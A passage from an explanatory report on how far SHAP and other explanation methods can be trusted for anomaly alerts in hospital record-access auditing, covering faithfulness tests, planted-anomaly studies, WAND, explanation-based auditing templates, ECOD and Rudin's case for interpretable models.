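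SHAP compares the alert with reference cases, some of which are far from it, so a model's behaviour far away can change a share even when its behaviour near the alert stays the same. Bilodeau and colleagues use this in their proof to construct a model with any chosen combination of share and behaviour near the alert. For example, one detector's score might rise steadily with the number of records opened, while another's peaks at 100 and then falls, and both could give the nurse's volume the same positive share. A positive share therefore doesn't imply that opening fewer records would have lowered the score, and a share of zero doesn't imply that the number made no difference.

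This worst-case result applies to a user who knows nothing about the model except the shares, and it excludes simple cases such as linear models. It doesn't transfer directly to an Isolation Forest, whose score changes in steps, or to features with only two values. But Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on eight ordinary datasets. SHAP came close to random guessing when they used it to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether small changes in a feature would affect it at all. On simple tabular data, cruder methods such as the model's gradient sometimes did better.

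Their remedy is to choose a specific question and then rerun the model. To learn whether the hour mattered, a hospital can rescore the access as if it had happened at 14:00. To test the effect of volume, it can rescore the access with 130 records, then 100, then 60. The answer comes directly from the detector, but someone still has to check that the altered access is possible.

### Shares that change from run to run

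KernelSHAP also introduces random error because it relies on sampling. Chen and colleagues found that estimates of conditional Shapley values converge more slowly when features are strongly correlated, as they often are in access logs.

Reducing the error takes more computing time. Psychoula and colleagues needed 39 seconds to explain one Isolation Forest result with 600 reference cases, and 319 seconds with 4,000. At those rates, explaining the 1,008 weekly alerts in the hypothetical hospital described earlier would take about 11 or 89 hours. TreeSHAP would be much faster.

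Software could also report the size of the error. Marques-Silva and colleagues use a sampling method that lets the user choose a margin of error and how often the estimate may fall outside it. They apply it to nuSHAP, but it can estimate any Shapley value. If the margin were 0.03, a reviewer would know that the difference between bars of 0.05 and 0.04 could be due to estimation error.

Retraining the detector is another source of instability. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are collinear, meaning that they carry overlapping information, no ranking can have all three of these properties:

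- It reflects the model.
- It stays the same when the model is retrained.
- It puts every feature in order.

Two equally good models can rely on different features from a correlated pair, so a feature ranking that is faithful to the model has to change when the model does. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging each feature's share over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the data can't separate two features.

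The result concerns overall rankings for supervised models, not single alerts from unsupervised ones. The instability shrinks in random forests as the number of trees grows, and an Isolation Forest also averages over many random trees, so it may be fairly stable. A hospital that retrains its detector every month could still find "night" at the top of the chart in March and "night shift" there in April, without any change in how staff behave. Averaging over 25 detectors would give a more stable description of the hospital's data, but a less exact account of the one detector that flagged the nurse.

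### When methods disagree

Psychoula and colleagues found that SHAP and LIME picked similar top features for the supervised fraud models but ranked them differently. They judged SHAP more reliable because its ranking was, on average, closer to the overall weights of a logistic regression. But those weights describe a different model, so they can't show which method was right about a random forest or a neural network.

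They also compared SHAP's top ten features for the Isolation Forest and the autoencoder, and only five appeared in both lists. That may not be a fault in SHAP, because two detectors can flag the same transaction for different reasons. Disagreement between SHAP and LIME about a single detector is more worrying, but both methods may still be working as intended, since LIME approximates the model's behaviour close to the case and SHAP compares the case with reference data. Two charts labelled "SHAP" may also disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that Sundararajan and Najmi identified four different definitions of a Shapley value for explaining a model.

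A reviewer who sees several of these charts may believe the one that fits their suspicion. If LIME ranks the hour first for the nurse's access and SHAP ranks it last, the reviewer can at least rescore the access with a daytime hour to see whether it still triggers an alert.

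## How faithfulness is tested, and what the tests found

The usual test of faithfulness is to change the features that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the score falls. Rescoring the nurse's access with a daytime hour is a small version of this test. Another test uses anomalies that researchers construct, so they know in advance which features are responsible. In the most detailed recent comparison, SHAP did better than chance on both tests. However, it was applied to only one detector, and that detector's built-in explanations did better than SHAP.

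### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test of one alert has four steps:

1. Rank the features by their shares, largest first.
2. Replace the top feature's value with a neutral one, such as the median across all accesses, and rescore the access.
3. Replace the second feature as well, then the third, until none of the original values is left.
4. Plot the scores and measure the area under the curve. A good ranking makes the score fall early, so the area is small.

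An insertion test starts with every feature replaced and restores the original values, again starting from the top of the ranking. A good ranking gives a large area in this test. Researchers often subtract the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single number, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does for image classifiers.

For the ward clerk's access at 03:20, SHAP ranked night access first, then the missing care link, then volume. If the average scores from that example stand in for the rescored accesses, the test gives these results:

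| Features changed so far | Score in deletion test | Score in insertion test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Night | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Night and care link | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| **Area under the curve** | **0.49** | **0.59** |

The difference is 0.10, and no other ranking of these three features does better. Reversing the ranking swaps the two curves and gives −0.10.

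The test uses the order of the bars, not their lengths. In the earlier example of a nurse working at night, the share for night was 0.24 with one set of reference data and 0.03 with another. Both charts would get the same mark because the missing care link comes first in each.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes other measures of faithfulness, which are not equivalent. "Comprehensiveness" is the drop in the model's output after removing the top few features, and "sufficiency" is the drop after keeping only those features. Another measure checks whether the shares add up to the right total. SHAP's shares always do, by construction, so a supplier who cites this as proof of faithfulness hasn't shown that the features are ranked correctly.

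### Problems with replacement values

Like SHAP itself, a deletion test can create accesses that never happen. Suppose each of a hospital's 40 departments has its own yes/no column, and no department accounts for half of the accesses. The median of every column is then "no", so replacing the surgical nurse's department values with the medians creates a record of a nurse with no department.

If the score then changes, the department may have mattered, or the detector may be reacting to the strange new case. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes this ambiguity for models in general. It is a particular problem for anomaly detectors because a strange replacement can raise the score. *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection* illustrates this with a photograph of wire mesh with one bent wire. Covering the bent wire with average pixel values leaves a blurred patch that doesn't look like normal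 mesh either, so a detector might still call the image anomalous.

The choice of replacement can also change which explanation method scores best. *Back to the Baseline* cites an experiment in which the ranking of six methods varied with the replacement values. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) replaced features with random draws from a standard normal distribution, and SHAP did worse than a random ranking, with a lower average insertion score. This result applies only to classifiers and one unusual kind of replacement.

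A good score on a faithfulness test can be misleading too. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, cites a "bizarrely incorrect" method called Fake-CAM that outperformed leading methods on existing faithfulness measures for images. A useful extra check is to scramble the model with random noise and explain the same case again. If the explanation stays the same, it can't be describing the model. According to the survey, many gradient-based methods for images fail this kind of check.

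### Planted anomalies

In a planted-anomaly test, researchers alter chosen features of otherwise ordinary data and check whether the explanation ranks those features first. They often report an AUROC, which here is the chance that a responsible feature ranks above an unrelated one. A random ranking scores 0.5. Unlike a deletion test, a planted-anomaly test has a right answer that doesn't come from the detector. *Evaluating Anomaly Explanations Using Ground Truth* says that such comparisons with the true causes are lacking.

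The result depends heavily on how obvious the anomalies are. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) shifted one to three features by 15 to 20 units and reports that its detector's explanations identified them almost perfectly. A comparable anomaly in an access log might be a clerk who opens 5,000 records in one night, which a reviewer could understand with little help from a chart. The scoring also used the true number of shifted features, which a reviewer wouldn't know, to decide how many top-ranked features to count.

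Reference data matter here as well. *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection* tested SHAP on business records containing fraud cases whose responsible features were already known. Only the reference data varied:

| Reference data | SHAP's average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Most similar normal case | 0.56 |
| Average of the training data | 0.74 |
| All zeros | 0.82 |
| Values optimised to look normal to the detector | 0.89 |

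LIME scored 0.76 using the training average. On these records, SHAP did little better than guessing when it compared each alert with the most similar normal case, which is a warning for a hospital that wants to compare alerts with their nearest neighbours.

### WAND against SHAP and LIME

*Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (Diop, 2026) uses both kinds of test to evaluate WAND, a new detector with built-in explanations. WAND examines the data along each feature separately and along many randomly chosen directions. A direction is a weighted mix of features, such as the number of records opened minus the number of patients on the ward. WAND measures how far a case lies beyond the normal range in each direction. The directions in which the case stands out are its "witnesses".

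WAND has two ways of turning this into an explanation. The witness version calculates feature j's share, before rescaling so that the shares add up to 1, as:

share = Σ over directions [contribution of the direction × |weight of j in it| × |value of j − median of j|]

A feature therefore gets a long bar if it weighs heavily in the witness directions and its value is far from the median. The gradient version multiplies the distance from the median by how steeply the score changes with that feature.

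On 47 public datasets, WAND had an average detection AUROC of 0.777 and Isolation Forest had 0.762. The difference was not statistically significant. Diop then tested the explanations in two ways. The planted test used synthetic data with 50, 100 or 200 features, of which three or six were responsible for each anomaly. In some anomalies each responsible feature shifted separately, while in others each value looked nearly normal but the combination broke the usual relationship between the features. The deletion and insertion test used 33 of the real datasets.

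| Explanation | Faithfulness | Datasets where at least as faithful as SHAP | Planted: separate shifts | Planted: broken relationship | Milliseconds per case | Extra detector queries per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAND, witness | 0.629 | 85% | 0.977 | 0.660 | 0.04 | 0 |
| WAND, gradient | 0.595 | 82% | 0.993 | 0.680 | 0.05 | 0 |
| SHAP | 0.515 | – | 0.887 | 0.632 | 229.94 | 9,745 |
| LIME | 0.337 | 21% | 0.585 | 0.504 | 18.96 | 600 |
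| ECOD's own | 0.290 | 21% | 0.968 | 0.635 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Isolation Forest's own splits | 0.031 | 3% | 0.498 | 0.499 | 5.93 | 0 |
| Random ranking | −0.004 | 3% | – | – | 0.00 | 0 |

(The planted columns are AUROCs. Faithfulness is the insertion area minus the deletion area, after dividing each case's scores by its original score, and can run from −1 to 1.)

SHAP clearly beat LIME, and WAND's own explanations beat both. The broken relationships, whose equivalent in an access log would be a rare combination of common features, were hard for every method. Even the best explanation ranked a responsible feature above an irrelevant one only 68% of the time.

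Diop applied SHAP and LIME only to WAND, the detector Diop had invented, so the results don't show how faithful SHAP would be to a hospital's Isolation Forest, local outlier factor or autoencoder. Diop used Isolation Forest and ECOD, a detector that scores each feature separately, to explain their own scores. Comparing ECOD's 0.290 with SHAP's 0.515 therefore compares two detectors as well as two explanations.

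The deletion test may also favour WAND, because WAND's witness and gradient explanations both measure how far each value is from the median, and the test replaces each value with that same median. An explanation that compares cases with other reference data doesn't have this advantage. Diop did not try other replacement values but suggests doing so in future work. Reversing a ranking swaps the insertion and deletion curves, so random rankings should average zero for any detector. The random ranking's score of about zero therefore does little to confirm the measure, although Diop takes it as confirmation.

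Diop acknowledges that the test on real data shows only "consistency with WAND's own score". A faithfulness of 0.629 does not show whether WAND flagged the right cases, or flagged them for a sensible reason.

### Reading an Isolation Forest's own splits

The Isolation Forest result comes from an appendix. Diop followed each flagged case through every tree and gave a vote to the feature used at each split, weighting splits near the top more heavily. The resulting feature ranking was no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50 on both kinds of planted anomaly.

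This is not very surprising, because the splits are random and a feature can appear near the top of a tree without helping to isolate the case. Diop calls this the simplest way to read the forest and did not test more elaborate ones, such as DIFFI. A method that measures how much each split shortens the path, like the one in *Why Are You Weird?*, could well do better. SHAP might too, because it works from changes in the forest's output.

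The result is still useful to a hospital choosing software, because a supplier might say that its explanations must be faithful since they come "directly from the model". Diop's appendix is a counterexample. These rankings came directly from the fitted trees, but the reader could learn almost nothing from them.

### Good detectors that couldn't locate the fault

*Detect, Explain, Interpret* (Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues, 2026) reports a planted test on a working cloud storage system. The researchers made 215 recordings of about 18 hours, each tracking 171 measurements such as processor load and disk activity. In 132 of the recordings, they caused faults by disconnecting disks, disrupting a server's network connection or killing software processes. Experts labelled the measurements that belonged to the targeted parts.

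The researchers took three of the best detectors and ranked the measurements by how much each added to the detector's score. They graded the rankings from 0 to 1, with more credit for putting the right measurements near the top. These are some of the results:

| Fault | Average number of affected measurements | CNN | KMeansAD | OmniAnomaly | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One disk | 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
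| One server | 47 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Software processes on several servers at once | about 101 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

Across all nine types of fault, no detector beat the random ranking by more than 0.03, and some scored about 0.1 below it. The single-disk result is the most worrying for access auditing, because a snooping session may also be unusual in only a few ways.

These rankings came from the detectors' own scores for each measurement, not from SHAP, and Stanzione and colleagues leave more refined methods to future work. The labels may also be too strict, because they cover only the parts that the researchers targeted. A failed disk makes other parts of the system work harder to rebuild the lost data, but a detector that flagged this extra work would get no credit for finding a real effect of the fault.

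In any planted test, when an explanation doesn't name the planted feature, the explanation may be unfaithful, or the detector may have relied on something else.

### Right for the wrong reason

Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended gestures from his trainer or other people. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues use his name for detectors that give the right answer because of irrelevant features.

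One of Kauffmann and colleagues' detectors was an autoencoder that found defects in photographs of bottles with an AUROC of 0.95. Its explanations matched the marked defects poorly, with an average similarity of about 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one photograph, a large piece of contamination sat in the middle of the bottle, but the explanation highlighted fine details near the edge. They subtract the average similarity from the AUROC to get a "Clever Hans score", here 0.69. This method assumes that the explanations are faithful. Unfaithful explanations of a sensible detector could produce the same score.

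A later paper, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024), has stronger evidence because it tested what the explanations implied. It studied a detector that compares each product photograph with similar photographs of undamaged products. The detector did well on five types of product, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.92. The explanations mostly highlighted the real defects, but part of the score came from very fine detail in the background.

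To test whether the detector depended on that detail, the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, one that smooths out fine detail. The F1 score fell to 0.80, and the share of defective products that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. When the researchers blurred the images beforehand so that the detector couldn't use the fine detail, the F1 score was 0.94 with the old shrinking method and 0.93 with the new one. The explanation had therefore revealed a real fault that the researchers could fix.

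These experiments used photographs and an explanation technique other than SHAP, so they aren't evidence about access logs. But the researchers blame the detectors' design more than the data, and something similar could happen in a hospital because an unsupervised detector has no labels to show it which features to ignore.

Suppose a detector's features include the workstation's code. One ward has just received new computers, whose codes are still rare in the log, and a clerk there keeps looking up neighbours' records. The detector correctly flags the clerk, but mainly because of the rare code. Six months later, the whole hospital has new computers. The codes are no longer rare, and the detector misses another clerk who does the same thing.

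A faithful explanation of the first alert would have given the workstation code the longest bar. That chart would have done well on a deletion test, because replacing the code lowers the score, even though the code is no reason to suspect anyone. An unfaithful chart that listed "no care link" and "many records opened" would have looked much more convincing, and the hospital would have kept using the faulty detector.

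### A test that a hospital could run

A hospital can combine planted anomalies with a more realistic kind of deletion test, using a copy of its own log:

1. Copy several months of the log to a secure test system and train the detector on the unaltered copy.
2. Choose some patterns of improper access before looking at any explanations. For example, a clerk might open a colleague's record without a care link, or a nurse might return five times to the record of a patient who left hospital a year ago.
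3. Plant each pattern by editing real accesses that didn't raise an alert, then recalculate their features. Keep the originals and list every feature that changed.
4. Score the edited accesses and count the alerts.
5. Run SHAP on those alerts, with the settings that reviewers normally use, and check whether the changed features are among the top three bars.
6. Put the original value of each changed feature back, first one at a time and then all together, and rescore the access.
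7. Repeat the test with different random seeds for the detector and for KernelSHAP, and with different reference data.

The fourth step tests the detector, not SHAP. If only 30 of 200 planted accesses raise alerts, good SHAP charts for those 30 won't help auditors find the other 170.

For the fifth step, the hospital needs to know how well guessing would do. If two of 20 features were changed, a random chart would have at least one of them in its top three about 28% of the time, but both less than 2% of the time. Requiring both is therefore a much better test.

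The sixth step helps separate a bad explanation from a detector that relied on the wrong thing:

| | SHAP ranks the planted feature highly | SHAP doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the feature lowers the score a lot | The chart agrees with the detector | The chart has missed something important |
| Restoring it barely changes the score | The chart may overstate the feature | The detector probably relied on something else |

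If either of two planted features is enough to raise the alert by itself, restoring only one will change little, so the hospital should also restore both together. Restoring both recreates the original access, which avoids the problem of impossible cases.

Repeating the explanations is practical if SHAP runs quickly. For 200 alerts, five seeds and two sets of reference data, the hospital needs 2,000 explanations. These would take about eight minutes at the speed Diop measured for SHAP, but about 22 hours at the 39 seconds per explanation that Psychoula and colleagues needed for an Isolation Forest. If "no care link" ranks at the top with one seed and near the bottom with another, reviewers shouldn't rely on its position in a single chart.

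Planted patterns can test only the kinds of snooping that somebody thought of, and they may not reveal that a detector depends on something irrelevant. The hospital can check for this by changing details that shouldn't matter. For example, it can swap the workstation codes of two similar wards throughout the test data without retraining the detector. If many alerts change, the detector depends on the codes, and the hospital should consider removing them from the detector's features.

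## Explaining the access instead of the score

A SHAP chart that passed all these tests would still explain only the detector's score. A reviewer also needs to know why the person opened the record, and the access log rarely contains the reason. Epic, a large supplier of record systems, told a US government committee that its software didn't capture a purpose with each access.

*Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) proposed searching data the hospital already holds for the reason someone opened a record. If a patient had an appointment with Dr Shah that morning, the appointment probably explains why Dr Shah opened the record. A hospital could instead make staff type a reason every time they open a record, as break-glass screens do for a few sensitive records. This would slow everyone down, and the reason would come from the person whose access is in question.

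### A reason as a path through the database

In this method, an explanation is a path that starts at the patient, passes through other tables in the hospital's database, and ends at the user who opened the record. A template is a query that finds every access with one kind of path. The template for appointments looks roughly like this:

```
SELECT log.entry, log.patient, log.user, appointments.date
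FROM log JOIN appointments
  ON appointments.patient = log.patient
  AND appointments.doctor = log.user
```

The last two lines require the appointment to be between the patient whose record was opened and the person who opened it. For each matching access, the software fills in a sentence, such as "Alice Brown had an appointment with Dr Shah on 9 March."

Paths can be longer. If Alice's appointment was with Dr Lee, and Dr Lee and Dr Shah both work in paediatrics, their shared department completes a path from Alice to Dr Shah. "Alice had an appointment with somebody" is not an explanation, because it doesn't lead to Dr Shah. When an access has several explanations, the software lists the shortest path first.

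Fabbri and LeFevre want a template either to explain an access or not, because they think people find probabilities hard to interpret. They also reject citing the user's access permission as an explanation. Hospitals give staff far wider access than they need, partly because residents and medical students can change departments every week.

A reviewer can check one of these sentences by looking up the appointment, which is much easier than checking a SHAP bar.

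### How the software finds templates

An administrator could write the templates by hand, but may not know every reason that staff have for opening records. Fabbri and LeFevre therefore wrote algorithms that suggest them. The simplest one works like this:

1. Start with every link that leads from the patient in the log to another table, such as appointments.
2. Count the accesses that each path covers, and drop any path below a minimum share of the log.
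3. Extend each remaining path by one link and count again.
4. If a path reaches the user who opened the record, save it as a template.
5. Stop at a maximum length and give the list to an administrator for approval.

Dropping rare paths early is safe because adding a link to a path can never increase the number of accesses it covers. With a minimum coverage of 1%, six days of data from the University of Michigan Health System produced 277 templates. Of these, 253 also appeared in every other period the researchers tried.

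Common paths aren't necessarily proper reasons for access, though. If the database included the staff directory, the software might suggest "the patient works in the same department as the user", because staff often look up their colleagues. But NHS England lists access to a colleague's record as a warning sign. The administrator has to decide which links are proper reasons without help from the counts.

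The algorithms also leave out conditions on dates, so an appointment from three years ago would explain an access today unless somebody added a time limit. This mattered less at Michigan because the researchers took appointments only from the weeks around each access.

### Working out who works together

Appointments usually name a doctor, so the appointment template can't explain why the doctor's nurse opened the record. Department codes often don't link the nurse to the doctor either. At Michigan, for example, "Pediatrics" and "Nursing-Pediatrics" were separate departments.

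Fabbri and LeFevre inferred working groups from the log, on the assumption that people who work together open the same records. The strength of the connection between users u and v is:

weight(u, v) = Σ 1/n²

The sum runs over every patient whose record both users opened, and n is the number of staff who opened that patient's record. A record that only two nurses opened adds 1/4 to the weight between them. A record that they and eight others opened adds only 1/100. A clustering algorithm then groups strongly connected users, and splits each group into smaller ones in the same way.

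This produced 33 top-level groups at Michigan. One clearly consisted of cancer centre staff. Another covered psychiatric care and included medical students who were on a psychiatry rotation that week, so a hospital would have to update the groups regularly.

The log used to define the groups also contains improper accesses, so two friends who often look up the same neighbours could resemble a small team. The weighting reduces the effect of mass snooping. About 40 staff opened the record of the injured child in Cambridgeshire, and that record would have added no more than 1/1,600 to the weight between any two of them.

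### What the 94% includes

The Michigan log contained about 4.5 million accesses from one week, by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. The abstract reports that the method explains over 94% of accesses, but this figure comes from the seventh day alone, after the researchers had used the first six to infer the groups. They counted an access as explained if at least one of these was true:

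- The user had an appointment with the patient.
- The user had a recorded visit with the patient.
- The user had produced a document about the patient.
- The user had opened the same record before.
- The user was in the same top-level inferred group as someone with an appointment, visit or document for that patient.

Repeat access does most of the work. Over the whole week, the first four templates explained 90% of accesses, but appointments, visits and documents explained only about 11% of *first* accesses, where a user opens a patient's record for the first time. Mined templates did better on the first accesses of the seventh day, with the help of extra data on laboratory tests, medication and radiology:

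| Mined templates | First accesses explained |
|---|---|
| Two links, such as an appointment with the user | 34% |
| Three links, typically combining two kinds of event | 51% |
| Four links, using the inferred groups | 73% |

Having opened a record before is a poor reason for opening it again. If a clerk looks up an ex-husband on Monday and again on Tuesday, Monday's access "explains" Tuesday's. A hospital could fix this by accepting a repeat access only if the first one had its own explanation. The total would then fall below 94%, perhaps far below. Users opened each record about nine times on average, so one unexplained first access could leave several repeats unexplained too.

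Fabbri and LeFevre also tested whether the templates explain too much. They added an equal number of fake accesses, made by pairing users and patients at random, and measured what share of the explained first accesses were real. That share was over 90% with the top-level groups but fell to 66% when they added the laboratory, medication and radiology data, meaning the templates explained about one fake access for every two real ones.

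Even the 90% is less reassuring than it sounds, because random pairs are easy to reject. Only about one in 3,000 possible pairs of user and patient appeared in the log. Real snoopers choose colleagues, neighbours and people on their own ward, who are much more likely to be linked to them in the database. The data had no labels for improper access, so the study can't show how often the method finds an innocent explanation for snooping.

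### When the link is missing or misleading

If the surgical nurse was covering a shift in maternity and the rota isn't in the database, no template will explain the 02:14 access. At Michigan, the departments with the most unexplained accesses included anaesthesiology and a team of nurses who help with intravenous lines throughout the hospital. A reviewer who treated "unexplained" as suspicious would keep investigating the staff who move between departments most.

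Links may also be in another organisation's system. NHS England warns that shared records can leave audit information spread across several organisations, and the same is probably true of referrals. Some accesses have no care link because staff opened the wrong patient's record by mistake, with no improper motive. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (2019), a paper on auditing hospital records, describes staff searching by name and date of birth and then choosing from a list that often includes approximate matches.

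The opposite error, where an inappropriate access appears to be explained, is harder to notice. A maternity nurse who opens a neighbour's record out of curiosity may still be linked to her through the ward they share. Even a nurse who is treating the patient might read ten-year-old psychiatric notes that have nothing to do with the treatment. The appointment template links a person to a patient regardless of which part of the record they opened.

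These errors matter a lot if a hospital uses missing explanations as its only alarm. The invented hospital from earlier has 10 improper accesses among 100,000 a week. If templates explain 94% of all accesses and half of the improper ones, 6,000 accesses remain unexplained, and five of them are improper. That is one in 1,200, about eight times better than picking accesses at random. That example's detector was about 80 times better than random.

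### Explanations for patients

Fabbri and LeFevre designed their method mainly for patients. In 2011, US regulators proposed that hospitals give patients a report naming everyone who had opened their electronic record. Patients would not recognize many of the names, probably including the radiologist who read their X-ray, so the researchers wanted a sentence beside each name explaining why that person had opened the record.

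*Understanding Patients' Experiences of Digital Ethics in a Digitalised Healthcare System* quotes a patient who noticed that a healthcare worker other than their dietitian had opened their past reports. The patient couldn't see why and felt uncomfortable. There may have been an ordinary reason, and one sentence explaining it might have been enough to reassure them.

Duffy (2013), in *Facilitating Patient and Administrator Analyses of Electronic Health Record Accesses*, built an interface for patients and administrators and tried it on several months of de-identified log data from Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago. The interface describes the entries in a patient's log and colours them by level of concern. Interchangeable modules supply the descriptions and colours. One uses notes and orders, another uses staff positions, and a third runs an anomaly detector.

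Patients can also supply facts that the hospital doesn't have. A template might explain a clerk's access by saying that the clerk works in the right department, while the patient might recognise the clerk as an ex-husband's new partner. An explanation worded as certain could discourage that patient from complaining, so "This person works with your doctor" should carry a warning if the software only inferred it from who opens the same records.

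### Later studies and commercial use

A 2013 follow-up by the same two researchers, *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information*, added the idea that certain departments are responsible for certain diagnoses. An oncology employee's access to a chemotherapy patient's record then has an explanation even without an appointment. Adding diagnosis information doubled the number of first accesses explained. However, the same rule also explains an oncology employee's access to the record of a neighbour with cancer, even when the employee has no work reason to open it.

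Daniel Fabbri's company, Maize Analytics, turned the approach into a product. In *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017), Fabbri reports that more than 300 hospitals and health facilities were using it. The software looks for connections between patients and employees, filters out 95–98% of accesses as appropriate, and ranks the rest by suspiciousness. These are a founder's figures from a presentation, and the filtering rate doesn't show how many of the removed accesses were actually appropriate.

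Fabbri, Bradley Malin and others also studied fixed rules in *Evaluating the effectiveness of auditing rules for electronic health record systems* (Hedda, Malin and colleagues, 2017). They took about eight million accesses from one week and examined those that met a high-risk rule, such as opening the record of a co-worker or relative. Five simple clinical reasons could explain between 16% and 43% of the flagged accesses, depending on the rule, so a reviewer could find a care link for many of these alerts without phoning anyone. The others weren't necessarily improper, since five reasons can't cover everything that hospital staff do.

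### Rules that already contain the reason

A fixed rule doesn't need SHAP, because the rule is the reason for the alert. UNC Health's *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record* describes software that combines personnel data with record activity to identify access to the records of co-workers, VIPs, relatives and neighbours. *To Warn or Not to Warn* reports that hospital alerts often carry predefined types like these to speed up inspection.

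Rules and templates can use the same kind of database link for opposite purposes. An appointment suggests that an access was proper, while a shared address suggests a private interest in the patient. Both links might exist at once, for example when a midwife has an appointment with a patient who shares her address.

NHS England lists 11 possible flags, including access to the record of someone who has died and access to several records with the same surname. Both also happen in ordinary work, such as a mortality review or a clinic appointment for twins. The main weakness of rules is that they catch only what somebody thought of. In Hoang's larger simulated log, they missed about half of the anomalies. Combinations of flags make this worse, because 11 flags form 55 pairs and few hospitals will want to write and maintain a separate rule for each.

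### ECOD, a detector that adds up extremes

ECOD, which Li, Zhao and colleagues published in 2022, learns what is unusual without labels but is nearly as easy to read as a rule. For each feature, it asks what share of accesses have a value at least as high as this one (the right tail), and what share have a value at least as low (the left tail). It then calculates three totals:

- left = −Σ ln(left-tail share)
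- right = −Σ ln(right-tail share)
- mixed = −Σ ln(share in the tail on each feature's longer side)

Each of the three sums covers all the features, and the anomaly score is the largest sum. Small shares have large negative logarithms, so rare, extreme values add the most.

Suppose a clerk opens an unusually large number of records, and this access has no care link:

| Feature | Share of accesses at least this high | Contribution |
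|---|---|---|
| Records opened that day | 0.5% | −ln(0.005) = 5.30 |
| No care link (1 if missing, 0 if not) | 10% | −ln(0.10) = 2.30 |
| **Score** | | **7.60** |

The left total is close to zero, and both features have their longer tail on the right, so the right and mixed totals are the same. The table shows the detector's entire calculation. A reviewer can say that volume contributed 5.30 because only one access in 200 came from somebody who opened that many records in a day. The calculation doesn't sample combinations of features, so it doesn't rely on unrealistic ones, such as a porter who prescribes drugs.

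The comparison group still matters. A night access adds 1.61 to the ECOD score if 20% of the hospital's accesses happen at night, but about 0.11 if the hospital compares night staff only with each other. Changing the comparison group changes both the score and the explanation, so the two can't come from different sets of accesses, as they can with SHAP. Duplicate columns are also a problem, because ECOD counts the same fact twice if the log has both "night" and "night shift".

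Most of the anomalies ECOD misses are unusual combinations of ordinary values. For example, when an access happens at night and has no care link, these two features add 1.61 and 2.30 to its score, or 3.91 together. They would add the same amount whether one access in 50 had both features or only one in 10,000. A triage nurse with a care link to every patient could easily score higher just by being busy. ECOD's explanations had the same weakness in Diop's test of WAND, where they did poorly on broken relationships.

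ECOD can also miss an unusual value that falls in a gap between common ones. If one group of staff opens about 10 records a day and another opens about 200, someone who opens 100 is unlike anybody else but isn't extreme in either direction.

A hospital can add "night and no care link" as a separate feature, but someone has to think of that combination first. If one access in 10,000 has both, the feature adds 9.21 to the score, and the reviewer can see exactly why.

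### The case against opaque models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that hospitals and courts shouldn't be explaining opaque models in the first place. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Rudin argues that they should use models people can understand directly. The paper makes several points that apply to access auditing:

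- An explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases.
- Even a correct explanation can leave out too much to be useful.
- People find it hard to combine an opaque score with facts that the model didn't have.
- For structured data with meaningful features, simple models are often about as accurate as complicated ones.

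Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending and that may draw on more than 130 factors. A short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida.

The first point applies less to SHAP than to methods that build a simple copy of the model, because SHAP is only meant to divide up one score. The second fits SHAP well, since two quite different detectors produced exactly the same three bars in the earlier ward clerk example. The third describes a reviewer's normal situation, because reviewers nearly always have information that the detector lacks, such as who was off sick. A reviewer who learns that a care link was merely recorded late can subtract 2.30 from the ECOD score, but subtracting the SHAP bar could give the wrong answer.

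The usual reply is that opaque models may catch what rules miss, and the Boston study gives this some support. On the labelled accesses, Menon and colleagues' model with hidden numbers ranked a proper access as more suspicious than an improper one in 0.8% of pairs, compared with 3.1% for the classifier using only named features. If those labels are representative, giving up the hidden numbers would mean missing some snooping or checking more innocent people to find it.

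Rudin answers that an interpretable model may be able to find the same patterns if someone works to build one. Li and colleagues offer some evidence for this in unsupervised detection, where ECOD outperformed 11 other methods overall on 30 benchmark datasets. But good results on ordinary benchmarks don't show that ECOD would catch a nurse who looks up a colleague's record.

Rudin proposed that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if an equally accurate interpretable one exists. Most hospitals can't apply this rule directly, because without labels they can't tell which detector is more accurate. They can instead run the earlier planted-access test on each detector and compare how many improper accesses each catches for the same number of alerts. If an Isolation Forest catches no more than ECOD and a good set of rules, the hospital has little reason to accept the extra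 difficulty of explaining it. If it does catch more, the hospital should look at what it caught, because some of those patterns could become new rules or features.

### Using a score and a care link together

A detector can put the strangest accesses at the top of the queue, and a template search can look for a reason for each one. Alerts are unusual accesses, so templates will probably explain fewer of them than of accesses in general. Suppose that, in a week at the invented hospital, they explain 70% of the proper alerts and three of the eight improper ones:

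| | Before the search | No care link found |
|---|---|---|
| Improper alerts | 8 | 5 |
| Proper alerts | about 1,000 | about 300 |
| Hours to check, at 15 minutes each | about 252 | about 76 |

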